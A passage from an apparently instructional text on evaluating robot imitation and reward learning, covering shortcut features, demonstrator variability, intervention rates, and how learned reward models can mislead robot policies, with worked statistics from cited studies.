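Retraining makes this convincing, because the policy's behaviour changed when the suspected demonstrations were removed. However, all the tests used a white background, the same condition used to choose the demonstrations. Testing the retrained policy on the other background would show whether it had stopped using the background or had only become better suited to white.

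The scores also become noisy with few rollouts. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simpler tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. The scores show which demonstrations are harmful but not which feature makes them so, and a person still has to look at the low-scoring ones and work out what they have in common.

The original method was practical only for small policies. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the computation for a billion-parameter VLA trained on 50 tasks from about 8,055 hours of processor time to 26. On six real-robot tasks, a policy trained on the best-scoring two-thirds of the demonstrations succeeded in 68% of 150 runs, compared with 60% for a policy trained on all of them and 50% for one trained on a random two-thirds. The gain over random selection is almost certainly not due to chance, but the gain over using all the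 data could be (p ≈ 0.15).

Another approach uses the demonstrations directly instead of training on them. The policy in *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) stores about 137,000 moments from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations. At each step it finds the stored moments most similar to the current one and combines the actions that followed them, so a tester can look up which demonstrations produced a movement. Such a policy is also a useful baseline, because if it does as well as a trained policy on a test, passing that test requires little more than recalling the right demonstration.

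### Does more varied data remove shortcuts?

Xing and colleagues tried two ways of repairing their two-camera experiment. They added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, or they used an image generator to show every demonstration from the other camera's angle:

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.6 | 20% |
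| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated camera views | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked even though the training data still lacked the crossed pairs. If each policy had ten runs on each crossed pair, the improvement from the third object is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001), while the evidence for the generated views is borderline (p ≈ 0.05). Pasting objects from one scene into another also reduced shortcuts, but the researchers did not measure whether the robot then completed more tasks.

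More variety in the demonstrations can also make a policy generalise worse. In simulation, giving each of ten tasks its own camera angle raised the number of angles from 2 to 10, but MiniVLA's success on the crossed tests fell to zero because each angle now identified a task. Large-scale pretraining didn't prevent the camera shortcut either. π0 had been pretrained on a large amount of robot data and still learned the shortcut from 40 demonstrations.

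So the variety has to be independent of the task. For the mug robot, the trainer could choose the mug, its position and the kettle's position at random before each demonstration. Random choices still leave some correlation by chance, typically about 0.14 between two features in 50 demonstrations. A safer plan is to pair every mug equally often with every kettle position. Features that are hard to vary, such as counter height, can stay fixed. A feature that never changes can't predict anything, so it can't become a shortcut, but the policy will have no experience of other counter heights.

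## How much of the result depends on who trained the robot?

Choosing the positions of the mug and kettle at random removes some accidental patterns from the demonstrations, but the demonstrations still come from a particular person. Trainers differ in skill, speed, patience and habits, all of which can affect the policy. When one person trains a robot with one method, the success rate reflects both the method and the trainer. If a colleague trains another robot with a rival method and gets a lower rate, the gap could come from the methods or from the trainers.

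If one person uses both training methods, differences between trainers can't affect the comparison, but that person may be better at one of the methods. This risk is greatest when the trainer also designed one of them, as when Knox trained the robot Nexi.

### One demonstrator, three ways to demonstrate

In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) compared three ways of giving demonstrations: moving the arm by hand, steering it with a virtual-reality controller, and steering it with a spacemouse (a kind of joystick). To keep differences in style out of the comparison, they trained every policy on data from one person, who had used none of the three methods before. That person practised each method equally, then gave 100 demonstrations with each for each of three tasks, switching methods every ten demonstrations.

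Moving the arm by hand produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did worse for pressing a sanitiser pump, because the robot has to replay a hand-guided movement to work out the commands that would produce it, and the replay went wrong when the arm had to push hard.

This was a fair comparison of the methods for that demonstrator, but the ranking may not hold for other people. Twelve students also tried all three methods, but Li and colleagues excluded the six with little or no experience from their analysis of data quality because their data were too noisy and varied. The team trained no policies on any of the students' data, so we don't know which method would produce the best policy for a novice.

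### How much do demonstrators differ?

Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, directly measured how much results varied between people. In a simulator, 18 novices and four experts each made 100 attempts to put a mug in a box, steering a five-fingered robot hand by moving their own hand in front of a sensor. The six novices who saw the robot hand's real shape averaged a 53% success rate, with a standard deviation between people of 26 percentage points. The experts averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

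The other novices saw a simplified hand. Six saw coloured points at the fingertips and joints, which block less of the view. Another six saw the same points, but only those on the thumb and index finger were coloured. This group succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 of 600 for the group that saw the real shape.

The attempts were not independent, because each group's attempts came from only six people. Independent attempts would have made the 20-point difference overwhelming evidence for the simplified display. If we count people instead of attempts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 49 points, so the better group may just have included more skilful people. Yamaguchi and colleagues report these results without a significance test because there were so few participants.

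They then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations at a time, drawn from everyone in a group. One type of policy received a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera, along with the robot's joint readings. The other received only the positions of points on the robot hand and two points on the mug. These are the shares of runs that succeeded within 400 steps:

| Who demonstrated, and what they saw | Policy receives the 3D point cloud | Policy receives hand and mug points |
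|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all points coloured | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger coloured | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, real hand | 62% | 70% |

The experts' demonstrations produced the best policies of both types. Every policy learned from the same number of successful demonstrations, so the gap must come from how the experts moved rather than how often they succeeded. The ranking of the novice groups depended on the policy's input. Among the novices, the group with the most successful demonstrations produced the worst policies of the first type and, narrowly, the best of the second.

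Yamaguchi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A person can act very consistently on a cue that the policy doesn't receive, and the training data will then contain different actions for seemingly identical situations. For example, the mug robot's trainer might always slow down on hearing the mug touch the rack. If the policy has no microphone input, the change of speed will appear random in its training data.

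The study trained each type of policy five times per group, each time on a fresh sample of demonstrations. But every sample came from the same few people, so the repeats can't show whether another six novices would produce the same ranking. Training a separate policy for each person would have shown how much of the variation between people carries over to the robot.

### When several people's demonstrations are mixed

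Large datasets need many demonstrators, whose habits can conflict. In *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to put a green cube on a plate and stack an orange one on top. With 150 demonstrations from one operator, the robot succeeded in 35 of 72 runs (48.6%). With 50 demonstrations from each of three operators, it succeeded in 16 of 72 (22.2%). The difference between these two policies is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002), although another training run might have changed the gap.

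The researchers blame differences in speed, pauses and style. If one operator hesitates above a cube and another goes straight down, the policy learns both "stay" and "move" from nearly the same image. Their remedy is to thin out each recording so that neighbouring points are about equally far apart on a combined scale,

distance = λ₁ × (distance the gripper moved) + λ₂ × (sum of its accelerations),

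where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A pause adds almost nothing to this distance, so most of it disappears. Slowing down to place a cube adds acceleration, so more of that stretch survives. The usual practice, which produced the success rates above, is to keep every third frame.

Thinning raised success to 52 of 72 runs with data from one operator and 33 of 72 with data from three. The single-operator policy led by 19 runs both before and after thinning, although the mixed policy improved more in relative terms, from 46% to 63% of the single-operator policy's success. Yang and colleagues conclude that thinning compensates for the differences between operators, but the simplest reading is that it helps with any operator's data and that most of the loss in success from mixing operators remains.

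The comparison also can't show that mixing the operators' demonstrations caused the worse performance. The other two operators may have given worse demonstrations than the first, in which case policies trained on either one's demonstrations alone would also do badly. A tester would need to train a policy on each operator's data separately, with the same number of demonstrations, before concluding that mixing was the cause.

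*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the paper behind robomimic, includes data suited to this kind of check. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and six others (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) gave 50 each. The experienced and inexperienced pairs differ mainly in skill, since each pair gave 100 demonstrations. Comparing the single operator's 200 demonstrations with the group's 300 is harder to interpret, because the number of people, their skill and the amount of data all differ.

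Better equipment can also make different operators' demonstrations more alike. *The Missing Touch* (2026) reports that finer touch feedback reduced the variability of demonstrations pooled across all participants. Less variation is not always better, though, because a policy trained on only one smooth path may be unable to return to it after drifting off.

### Approval depends on what the robot did before

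Even a single trainer doesn't apply a fixed standard when giving evaluative feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight across the forbidden squares, others an "alright" dog that took a detour, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, everyone saw the dog take the detour.

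The researchers compared the feedback, on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of that third round, which was the same for everyone. People who had seen the bad dog gave it +9.8 on average, those who had seen the "alright" dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good one gave it −10.8. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. People apparently judged the step by whether the dog had improved on its earlier behaviour.

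A quantity called the advantage captures this pattern:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average total from following the current policy in the first place. Suppose a clean grasp of a mug is worth 10, a clumsy grasp 5 and a miss 0. For a robot that nearly always misses, V is about 0 and a clumsy grasp has an advantage of +5. Once the robot nearly always grasps cleanly, V is about 10 and the same clumsy grasp has an advantage of −5.

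A reward model that pools early and late feedback on clumsy grasps would average it to zero and learn nothing about them. Two trainers with identical standards could also produce different policies because one started with a better robot. A fair comparison therefore has to give every trainer the same starting policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on this finding, so it treats each button press as an estimate of the advantage. On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only three of them. But the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used teaching strategies that suit COACH, such as giving less praise as a behaviour improves. Part of COACH's lead may therefore come from the trainer.

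One of TAMER's failures doesn't depend much on the trainer's skill. The researchers praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then later praised it only once. TAMER counted the single praise as a lower score, so the score for staying fell below the score for driving forward and the robot drove off.

### Does a cute robot get too much praise?

Eggers and colleagues compared a cute robot face with a plain one, but their results are only weak evidence that a robot's appearance changes the feedback it gets. The p-value for the ratio of praise to criticism was 0.061 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. It would be about 0.12 in the usual two-sided test, so their conclusion that cuteness has a statistical effect on feedback is too strong.

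The experiment had other problems. People tended to give higher ratings to the robot they saw first, and the gripper stopped working for some participants. Each person also judged a random sample of recorded runs, so some may have seen better runs than others. Nobody trained a policy on the feedback, so even a real effect on button presses might not change what a robot does. To check whether it would, a tester could show two groups the same recordings with different faces, fit a reward model to each group's feedback, and compare the resulting policies.

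### Nine trainers, one policy each

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people each spend 15 minutes training a program to play an Atari bowling game from its screen images. In six cases, the trained program scored higher than its trainer. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one gifted trainer, at least in a simple game with four possible actions.

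Warnell and colleagues plot a separate learning curve for each trainer, and the curves differ. But each person trained only one program and learning is partly random, so these differences combine the trainer's effect with chance. Averaging over nine people makes the overall result more reliable, but separating the two causes would require several training runs per person.

### What a falling intervention rate can mean

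When people train a robot with corrections, they often measure progress by how much help it needs. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, used this measure alongside ordinary tests. Their operators held a small copy of the robot's arm, which followed the policy's movements. They took control by touching the grip and returned it to the policy by letting go. The researchers used human-gated DAgger and retrained the policy after each round.

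Three operators with different amounts of experience each trained a robot to hang a mug on a rack, in three rounds of 25 runs. The researchers report the cumulative intervention share, which is the fraction of all recorded time so far in which the person was in control:

| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 | Estimated average for rounds 2 and 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
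| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% | 12.6% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming every round lasted equally long. It is useful because a cumulative share includes the first round, which hides part of any later change. By this estimate, the second operator intervened about twice as much as the others at first, but later needed to intervene about as much as they did.

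Improved policies are the obvious explanation for these numbers, but there are other possible ones. The operator may become more tolerant and let the robot struggle for longer before stepping in. Practice may also help the operator make corrections faster, which reduces their time in control even if the robot makes just as many mistakes. Or the mug may happen to start in easier positions in later rounds.

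To separate a better policy from these alternatives, a tester would run the policy after each round from a fixed set of starting positions, with nobody allowed to step in, and count successes. If intervention falls during training, the policy has improved if successes in these trials rise, while the operator or the starting positions used in training have changed if successes stay flat.

Ai and colleagues ran unaided trials in their main experiment, where the mug-hanging policy went from 6 successes in 25 runs to 23 in 25 after four rounds of corrections. Intervention also fell across their eight tasks, so in that experiment less intervention went with better policies. For the three operators, however, they report only intervention measures, which can't show whose policy ended up best. The operator who intervened least might have trained the best robot, or might have been the most willing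 to let it fail.

A further check would measure changes in the operator. At the end of training, the tester would rerun the first round's policy without telling the operator which policy was running. If the operator intervenes less than before from the same starting positions, either their standard for stepping in or their skill has changed. One way to tell these apart may be to use the setup from the simulated tasks in *I3L*, where a person decided when to step in and when to hand back control, but a program generated the correcting movements, so the person's steering skill could not affect the result.

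### Separating the trainer from luck in training

To measure a trainer effect, a study needs several trainers and more than one policy from each. It could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit trainers from the people who will use the robot, and give them all the same instructions, practice time and starting policy.
2. Fix either the training time or the number of demonstrations. A time limit gives quick trainers credit for producing more data, while a fixed number tests only the quality of what they produce.
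3. Train several policies on each person's data, changing only the random seed.
4. Test every policy from the same starting states, in random order, both in the training kitchen and in one that no trainer used.
5. Have people who trained none of the robots judge the runs, without knowing which policy is running.

To compare two methods, every trainer should use both, with half of them starting on each.

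Step 3 is simple for demonstrations because the recordings stay the same. With corrections or button presses, a different seed changes what the robot does, which changes how the trainer responds. Repeating the training then takes another session with the same person, so the result also depends on how well that person trains the robot that day.

Here is an invented example. Four people each demonstrate the mug task, a tester trains three policies on each person's data, and each policy attempts 100 runs:

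| Trainer | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92% | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| Ben | 83% | 76% | 69% | 76% |
| Chloe | 70% | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Dev | 65% | 53% | 50% | 56% |

The tester treats each success rate as the overall average plus a trainer effect, a seed effect and random error from the limited number of trials, and estimates the variance of each part in squared percentage points:

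- **Trials.** A success rate p measured over 100 runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/100. Averaged over the 12 policies, this is about 20.
- **Seeds.** The three rates for each trainer have an average variance of 57. That includes the 20 from the trials, so the seeds account for about 37.
- **Trainers.** The four trainers' averages have a variance of 155. Each is an average of three policies, so seeds and trials contribute 57/3, or 19, and the trainers account for about 136.

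The total is 193, of which about 70% comes from the trainers, 19% from the seeds and 10% from the trials. A tester who had only Ana's first policy would report 92%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 96%. That interval does not predict what the next trainer will get, and the other 11 policies all fall below it.

The overall average is 70%, with a margin of about ±3 points if the 1,200 runs are treated as independent. If the trainers are treated as the independent units instead, the margin is about ±20 points, because the study has only four of them. Running more trials on the same 12 policies would hardly narrow this wider margin. Recruiting 12 trainers and training one policy for each would reduce the standard error from about 6 points to 4 with the same number of runs. The tester could then no longer separate the effect of the trainer from that of the seed, so two policies per trainer is a reasonable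 compromise.

Four trainers are also too few to estimate precisely how much trainers vary. The standard deviation of their averages is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 46.

### Error or personal preference?

A household robot is supposed to learn some of the differences between trainers that have so far counted as a nuisance. Ana may want mugs on the left of the rack and Ben may want them on the right, just as Chernova and Thomaz's household wants a certain knife kept out of the dishwasher. A policy trained on both people's demonstrations might not satisfy either of them.

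The movement alone often doesn't show which kind of difference it is. Suppose Ana holds each mug upside down over the sink for three seconds. She may be letting it drain or looking for the right button. Yang and colleagues' thinning method would remove most of that pause in either case, which would be a mistake if she wanted the mug drained.

Ana can settle some cases by writing down what she wants before training starts. A tester can also have her demonstrate the task both with a joystick and by moving the robot's arm by hand. If she pauses only with the joystick, the joystick is probably the cause. If she pauses with both methods, and only when the mug is wet, the pause is probably a preference.

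The tester can then score every policy against each trainer's written rules and against a common rule that the mug must end up unbroken on the rack. Suppose Ana's policy meets the common rule in 90% of runs, her own rules in 85% and Ben's in 20%, while Ben's policy shows the reverse pattern. Both policies have learned their trainers' preferences, and scoring them only on Ben's rules would make Ana look like a bad teacher. If Ana's policy meets the common rule in only 50% of runs, her preferences can't explain the failures. The judges should still be people who trained none of the robots, since Ana may forgive a familiar mistake that her written rules don't allow.

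## What if the robot was trained on a reward learned from human judgements?

Ana, who wants her mugs on the left of the rack, could give preference labels instead of demonstrations. Engineers could then fit a reward model to her labels and train the policy on it. If the robot puts mugs in the wrong place, the policy may have learned badly, or it may have learned well from a reward model that misrepresents what Ana wants. Engineers can't tell which from a success rate.

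### From choices to a policy

A reward model scores every step of a run, and the steps add up to a total, R, for the trajectory. To connect these totals with Ana's choices, engineers usually use the Bradley–Terry model from RoboArena's rankings, with totals in place of abilities. The probability that she prefers trajectory B to trajectory A is then

exp(R_B) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)].

If a run that places the mug gently has a total score of 3 and one that drops it has a total of 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that Ana prefers the gentle run. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of all the choices people made, which is the product of the probabilities for each labelled pair. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, using the reward model to score its attempts.

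Ana's answers constrain only the differences in total reward between runs she watched. They give little information about which steps contributed to each total, and none about behaviour that wasn't in the videos. Reinforcement learning can train the robot towards any behaviour with a high learned reward, including behaviour that nobody has judged.

### Accurate reward models that produced failing robots

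Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage this can do in three simulated tasks: moving a jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known formula for the true reward, so a program could generate error-free preference labels without human judges.

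For each task, the researchers took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories ranging from expert to useless. They labelled all 52,326 possible pairs, fitted a reward model, and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three random seeds:

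| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Increasing the number of labelled pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% for feeding, but only from 4% to 10% for reaching and from 0% to 1% for scratching.

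The feeding robot shows how a reward model can be right about nearly every test pair and still teach the wrong behaviour. Let y be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, in centimetres, with negative numbers in front of the face. The true reward falls as the spoon's distance from the mouth, |y|, grows, so it is highest at y = 0. The learned reward rose with y. Both rewards increase as the spoon moves from −20 to 0, and since nearly all the training runs approached from the front, the two rewards ranked nearly all pairs the same way. At y = 15, past the mouth, the true reward is lower than at y = 0, but the learned reward is higher. The policy therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

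Shortcuts in imitation often rely on an irrelevant feature such as the background, but a feeding robot should use the position of the spoon, so removing irrelevant inputs didn't help here. It did help with reaching, where the reward model had given joint speed a small positive weight because fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the training data. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than any movement in the data, so even the small weight gave it more reward than touching the target would have.

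Missing information can also ruin a reward model. In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food's location from the reward model. The policy trained on the resulting reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of runs, compared with 97% when the reward model had the location. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs without observing the food. A reward model may therefore need sensors that the policy doesn't need. If Ana cares how hard the mug hits the rack, a reward model that receives only camera images may never learn that preference.

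### Scoring two policies under two rewards

Tien and colleagues also checked whether the policies had failed because of the reward or because of the training. They scored each policy under each reward. For feeding, the average totals were:

| Policy | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 277 | −27 |
| Trained on the true reward | 124 | 129 |

The two rewards have different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. The learned reward gives the failing policy more than twice the score of the good one. The problem is therefore the learned reward, and further training would only push the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

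The result was different for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With the largest set of labels, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191 under that reward, and the policy trained on the true reward scored 816. Under the true reward, they scored 1,237 and 3,447. The learned reward ranked the better policy first, so a higher-scoring policy existed and training had failed to find it. The researchers attribute this to the optimisation, which longer training or better settings might fix. With the smallest set of labels, the learned reward ranked the worse policy first, 1,608 to 1,101, so the reward itself was at fault.

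The test is more conclusive when it finds a fault in the reward than when it doesn't. A reward model that ranks one good policy above one bad policy may still overrate some behaviour that neither shows. A stronger optimiser might find that behaviour, so the tester should repeat the comparison after each round of training.

In a real kitchen, there is no true reward function to test against, and no policy trained on one. Successful demonstrations by a skilled person can stand in for that policy, and human judges can stand in for the true reward. If the judges rate the demonstrations above the robot's runs and the reward model ranks them the other way round, the learned reward is wrong.

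### When the reward is right and the policy still goes wrong

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the player is correctly rewarded for collecting a coin. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a policy can learn to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

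The mug robot could make the same mistake if the rack always stood to the right of the sink. Once somebody moves the rack to the left, the robot might carefully set the mug down on the bare counter where the rack used to be. To find the cause, a tester can have the reward model score the robot's runs against a person's successful ones, in the training kitchen and in the rearranged one:

| Scores in the training kitchen | Scores in the rearranged kitchen | Likely cause |
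|---|---|---|
| Robot fails but scores higher | Either | Wrong reward |
| Robot fails and scores lower | Robot fails and scores lower | Optimisation fell short |
| Both succeed, similar scores | Robot fails but scores higher | Wrong reward that the training kitchen concealed |
| Both succeed, similar scores | Robot fails and scores lower | Policy does not generalise |

The last row covers two kinds of failure. A robot that neatly puts the mug where the rack used to be has learned the wrong goal, while one that drops the mug on the way lacks the skill. To tell them apart, the tester has to watch what the robot attempts, as in the crossed tests for shortcuts.

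The robot can correct its behaviour by practising in the rearranged kitchen without any new labels, but only if the reward is right. Otherwise, the practice will strengthen the mistake.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built six small grid-world tasks designed to make reward models learn the wrong reward. In some of these, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Successful runs end with the robot standing still at the goal, so still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward the robot for stopping anywhere. Over five random seeds, the methods they compared differed mostly in how often the reward model learned the false goal. A tester who fits only one reward model could therefore easily get one that avoided the false goal by luck.

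### Why a small average error can be expensive

A short argument shows what a reward model has to get right. Suppose the trained policy is the best possible one under the learned reward. Then

true reward lost ≤ average error on the ideal policy's runs + average error on the trained policy's runs.

This holds because the trained policy scores at least as high as the ideal one under the learned reward. If the trained policy is actually worse, the reward model must have scored the ideal policy too low, the trained one too high, or both.

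Test accuracy measures neither of these errors, because the test pairs come from the training distribution. If one odd behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 training runs, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but scores everything else perfectly, the average error on the test data is 0.01 points. But if a policy learns to do only that behaviour, the reward model overrates every run by 10 points. If the behaviour never occurred in the data, the measured error would be zero. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Fluri and others that makes the same point, that low prediction error need not mean a small loss after optimisation.

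### Testing a reward nobody can write down

Without a true reward to measure against, a tester can start by asking people who gave none of the preference labels to judge the robot's behaviour blind. The policy then can't score well just by satisfying a quirk of the reward model or of the person who supplied its labels.

To test the reward model itself, the tester should collect new preference labels on the trained policy's own behaviour, comparing its runs with one another and with demonstrations, and count how often the reward model agrees with those labels. The report should list this result separately, because combining it with older test results can hide poor agreement on the new pairs. If the model agreed with only 20 of 50 new labels but 97.6% of 1,770 old ones, its overall accuracy would still be 96%.

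Fresh labels are more reliable for detecting a problem with the learned reward than for fixing it. Tien and colleagues repeatedly added runs from the latest policy to the training data, relabelled the pairs, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

A good policy can also hide a bad reward model when the two were trained together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by freezing the reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. On HalfCheetah, giving the original policy more practice between rounds of labelling improved that policy but made the new ones worse. The researchers suspect that the labelled runs contained mostly good behaviour by then, so the reward model learned little about the poor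 behaviour of an untrained policy. In a simpler task with two rooms, averaging five reward models prevented the failures.

Retraining is an especially useful test if other people will reuse the reward. A household that keeps the original policy can discard the reward model, but a company that plans to train robots for other kitchens needs it to work there. The company could freeze the reward model, train a new policy in a kitchen with a different layout, and have people judge the results. It should also vary the length of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on corrected rewards in three simulated environments, and all came close to the best possible performance. But in the glucose monitoring simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had while the reward was being corrected.

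### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to compare rewards directly. The best-known measure is EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best. For example, one reward might add a point for every centimetre the mug moves towards the rack and subtract a point for every centimetre it moves away. These bonuses cancel if the robot moves back and forth, so they don't favour one route over another. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, EPIC converts both rewards to a standard form without such bonuses and then calculates the Pearson distance,

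√[(1 − ρ)/2],

where ρ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of situations. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the original experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it would do, even in environments absent from the training data.

The situations used to compare two reward models can change which one looks more accurate. Tien and colleagues compared two reward models for feeding, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy labels. The noisy one was closer to the true reward in the situations used to train the reward models (0.136 against 0.165), but the clean one was closer in the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.130 against 0.164). The second comparison is the relevant one for the policy, but a tester can make it only after training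 a policy.

EPIC's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small EPIC distance sets no proportionate limit on the share of the available reward that a policy might lose, and that two rewards can have a nonzero EPIC distance and still rank every policy identically.

For a real robot, the largest obstacle is that there is no true reward to compare the learned one with. A tester can still compare reward models fitted to the same labels from different random seeds. A large distance between them is a warning that at least one is wrong, but a small distance is only mildly reassuring because they could all have learned the same mistake.

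### What robot reward models score on held-out tests

Many robot reward models are now vision-language models that estimate a robot's progress from a video and a written instruction, rather than models that learn a single task from one person's labels. A laboratory can use one on a new task without collecting any judgements, so it is important to test these models on tasks and robots they were not trained on.

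*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,831 videos covering 14 types of robot. Each model rates every video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and its error is the average distance between its ratings and human-checked ratings. No task description appears in both the training and test data. Of the 22 models tested, the paper's own RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, at 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robots, had an error of 0.906.

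Public robot datasets contain mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues created many of the failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting it short. The robot still moves competently in these videos, but a policy in training can fail in ways that no demonstrator would. RoboReward 8B's error was higher, at 0.768, on the part of the benchmark that uses real policy runs from RoboArena.

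The ranking carried over to real training. Lee and colleagues improved a policy by reinforcement learning on two tasks, moving a toy monkey and opening a drawer, and ran 20 trials of each result:

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person labelling success | 75% | 90% |

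With 20 trials, even the larger gap between RoboReward and the human labeller could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19). In simulation, the accuracy of a reward model had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it, and the researchers conclude that accuracy on held-out data is a good guide to a reward model's usefulness.

Tien and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but differences between the two studies probably explain the conflict. Lee and colleagues compared reward models that ranged from untrained for the task to fully trained, and the worst ones unsurprisingly produced worse policies. Tien and colleagues' reward models were all already accurate. Lee and colleagues also used a method that steers an existing policy instead of training one from scratch, which makes behaviour as strange as a spinning arm less likely.

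Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a rival reward model on more than a million trajectories, including many failures. Their held-out test contains 976 trajectories that three universities recorded with six kinds of body (one of them human hands), three of which were absent from the training data. They report two main scores:

- **Rising progress.** In videos of successful runs, the predicted progress should rise over time. Robometer's correlation with time was 0.94, compared with 0.88 for RoboReward 8B. This is a weak test, because a model that ignored the robot and counted frames would score a perfect 1.
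- **Ranking.** The model should give the highest final score to a success, less to a poor attempt and least to a failure. On a scale from −1 to 1, Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that Robometer put 82% of pairs in the right order.

In reinforcement learning on a real robot, Robometer raised π0's success rate from 20% to 85% on a simple task, compared with 55% for the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

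### A reward that taught success and failure together

Robometer turned out to have a milder form of the same weakness. Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. They started from a policy that succeeded in 17% of runs and opened the wrong drawer instead in 14%, and trained copies of it on different rewards. These are the average changes:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer | Robometer's average score |
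|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10 points | +11 points | +0.137 |
| RoboReward 8B | +6 points | +12 points | +0.057 |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +14 points | +2 points | +0.062 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14 points | +2 points | +0.127 |

Training on Robometer would have looked good to a developer who tracked only the success rate. The problem also occurred on a real arm. In 120 trials per condition, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 8% of runs before either kind of training, 24% after training on Robometer, and 10% after training on true completion.

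The reward model's overall accuracy also hid the problem. If you pick a success and a failure at random, Robometer gives the success a higher score 85% of the time. But most of the failures are runs in which the robot achieves very little, and these are easy to recognise. When the failure is a run that opens the wrong drawer, the success scores higher only 54% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

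Training can increase a type of failure even when the reward model scores it below success. When training penalises a policy for straying from its original behaviour, the ideal result is

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes make up 17% of runs and score 0.8, wrong-drawer runs make up 14% and score 0.7, and other failures make up 69% and score 0.2. With β = 0.5, the new frequencies are 35%, 23% and 42%. Wrong-drawer runs become more common because they score far better than the feeble failures they replace.

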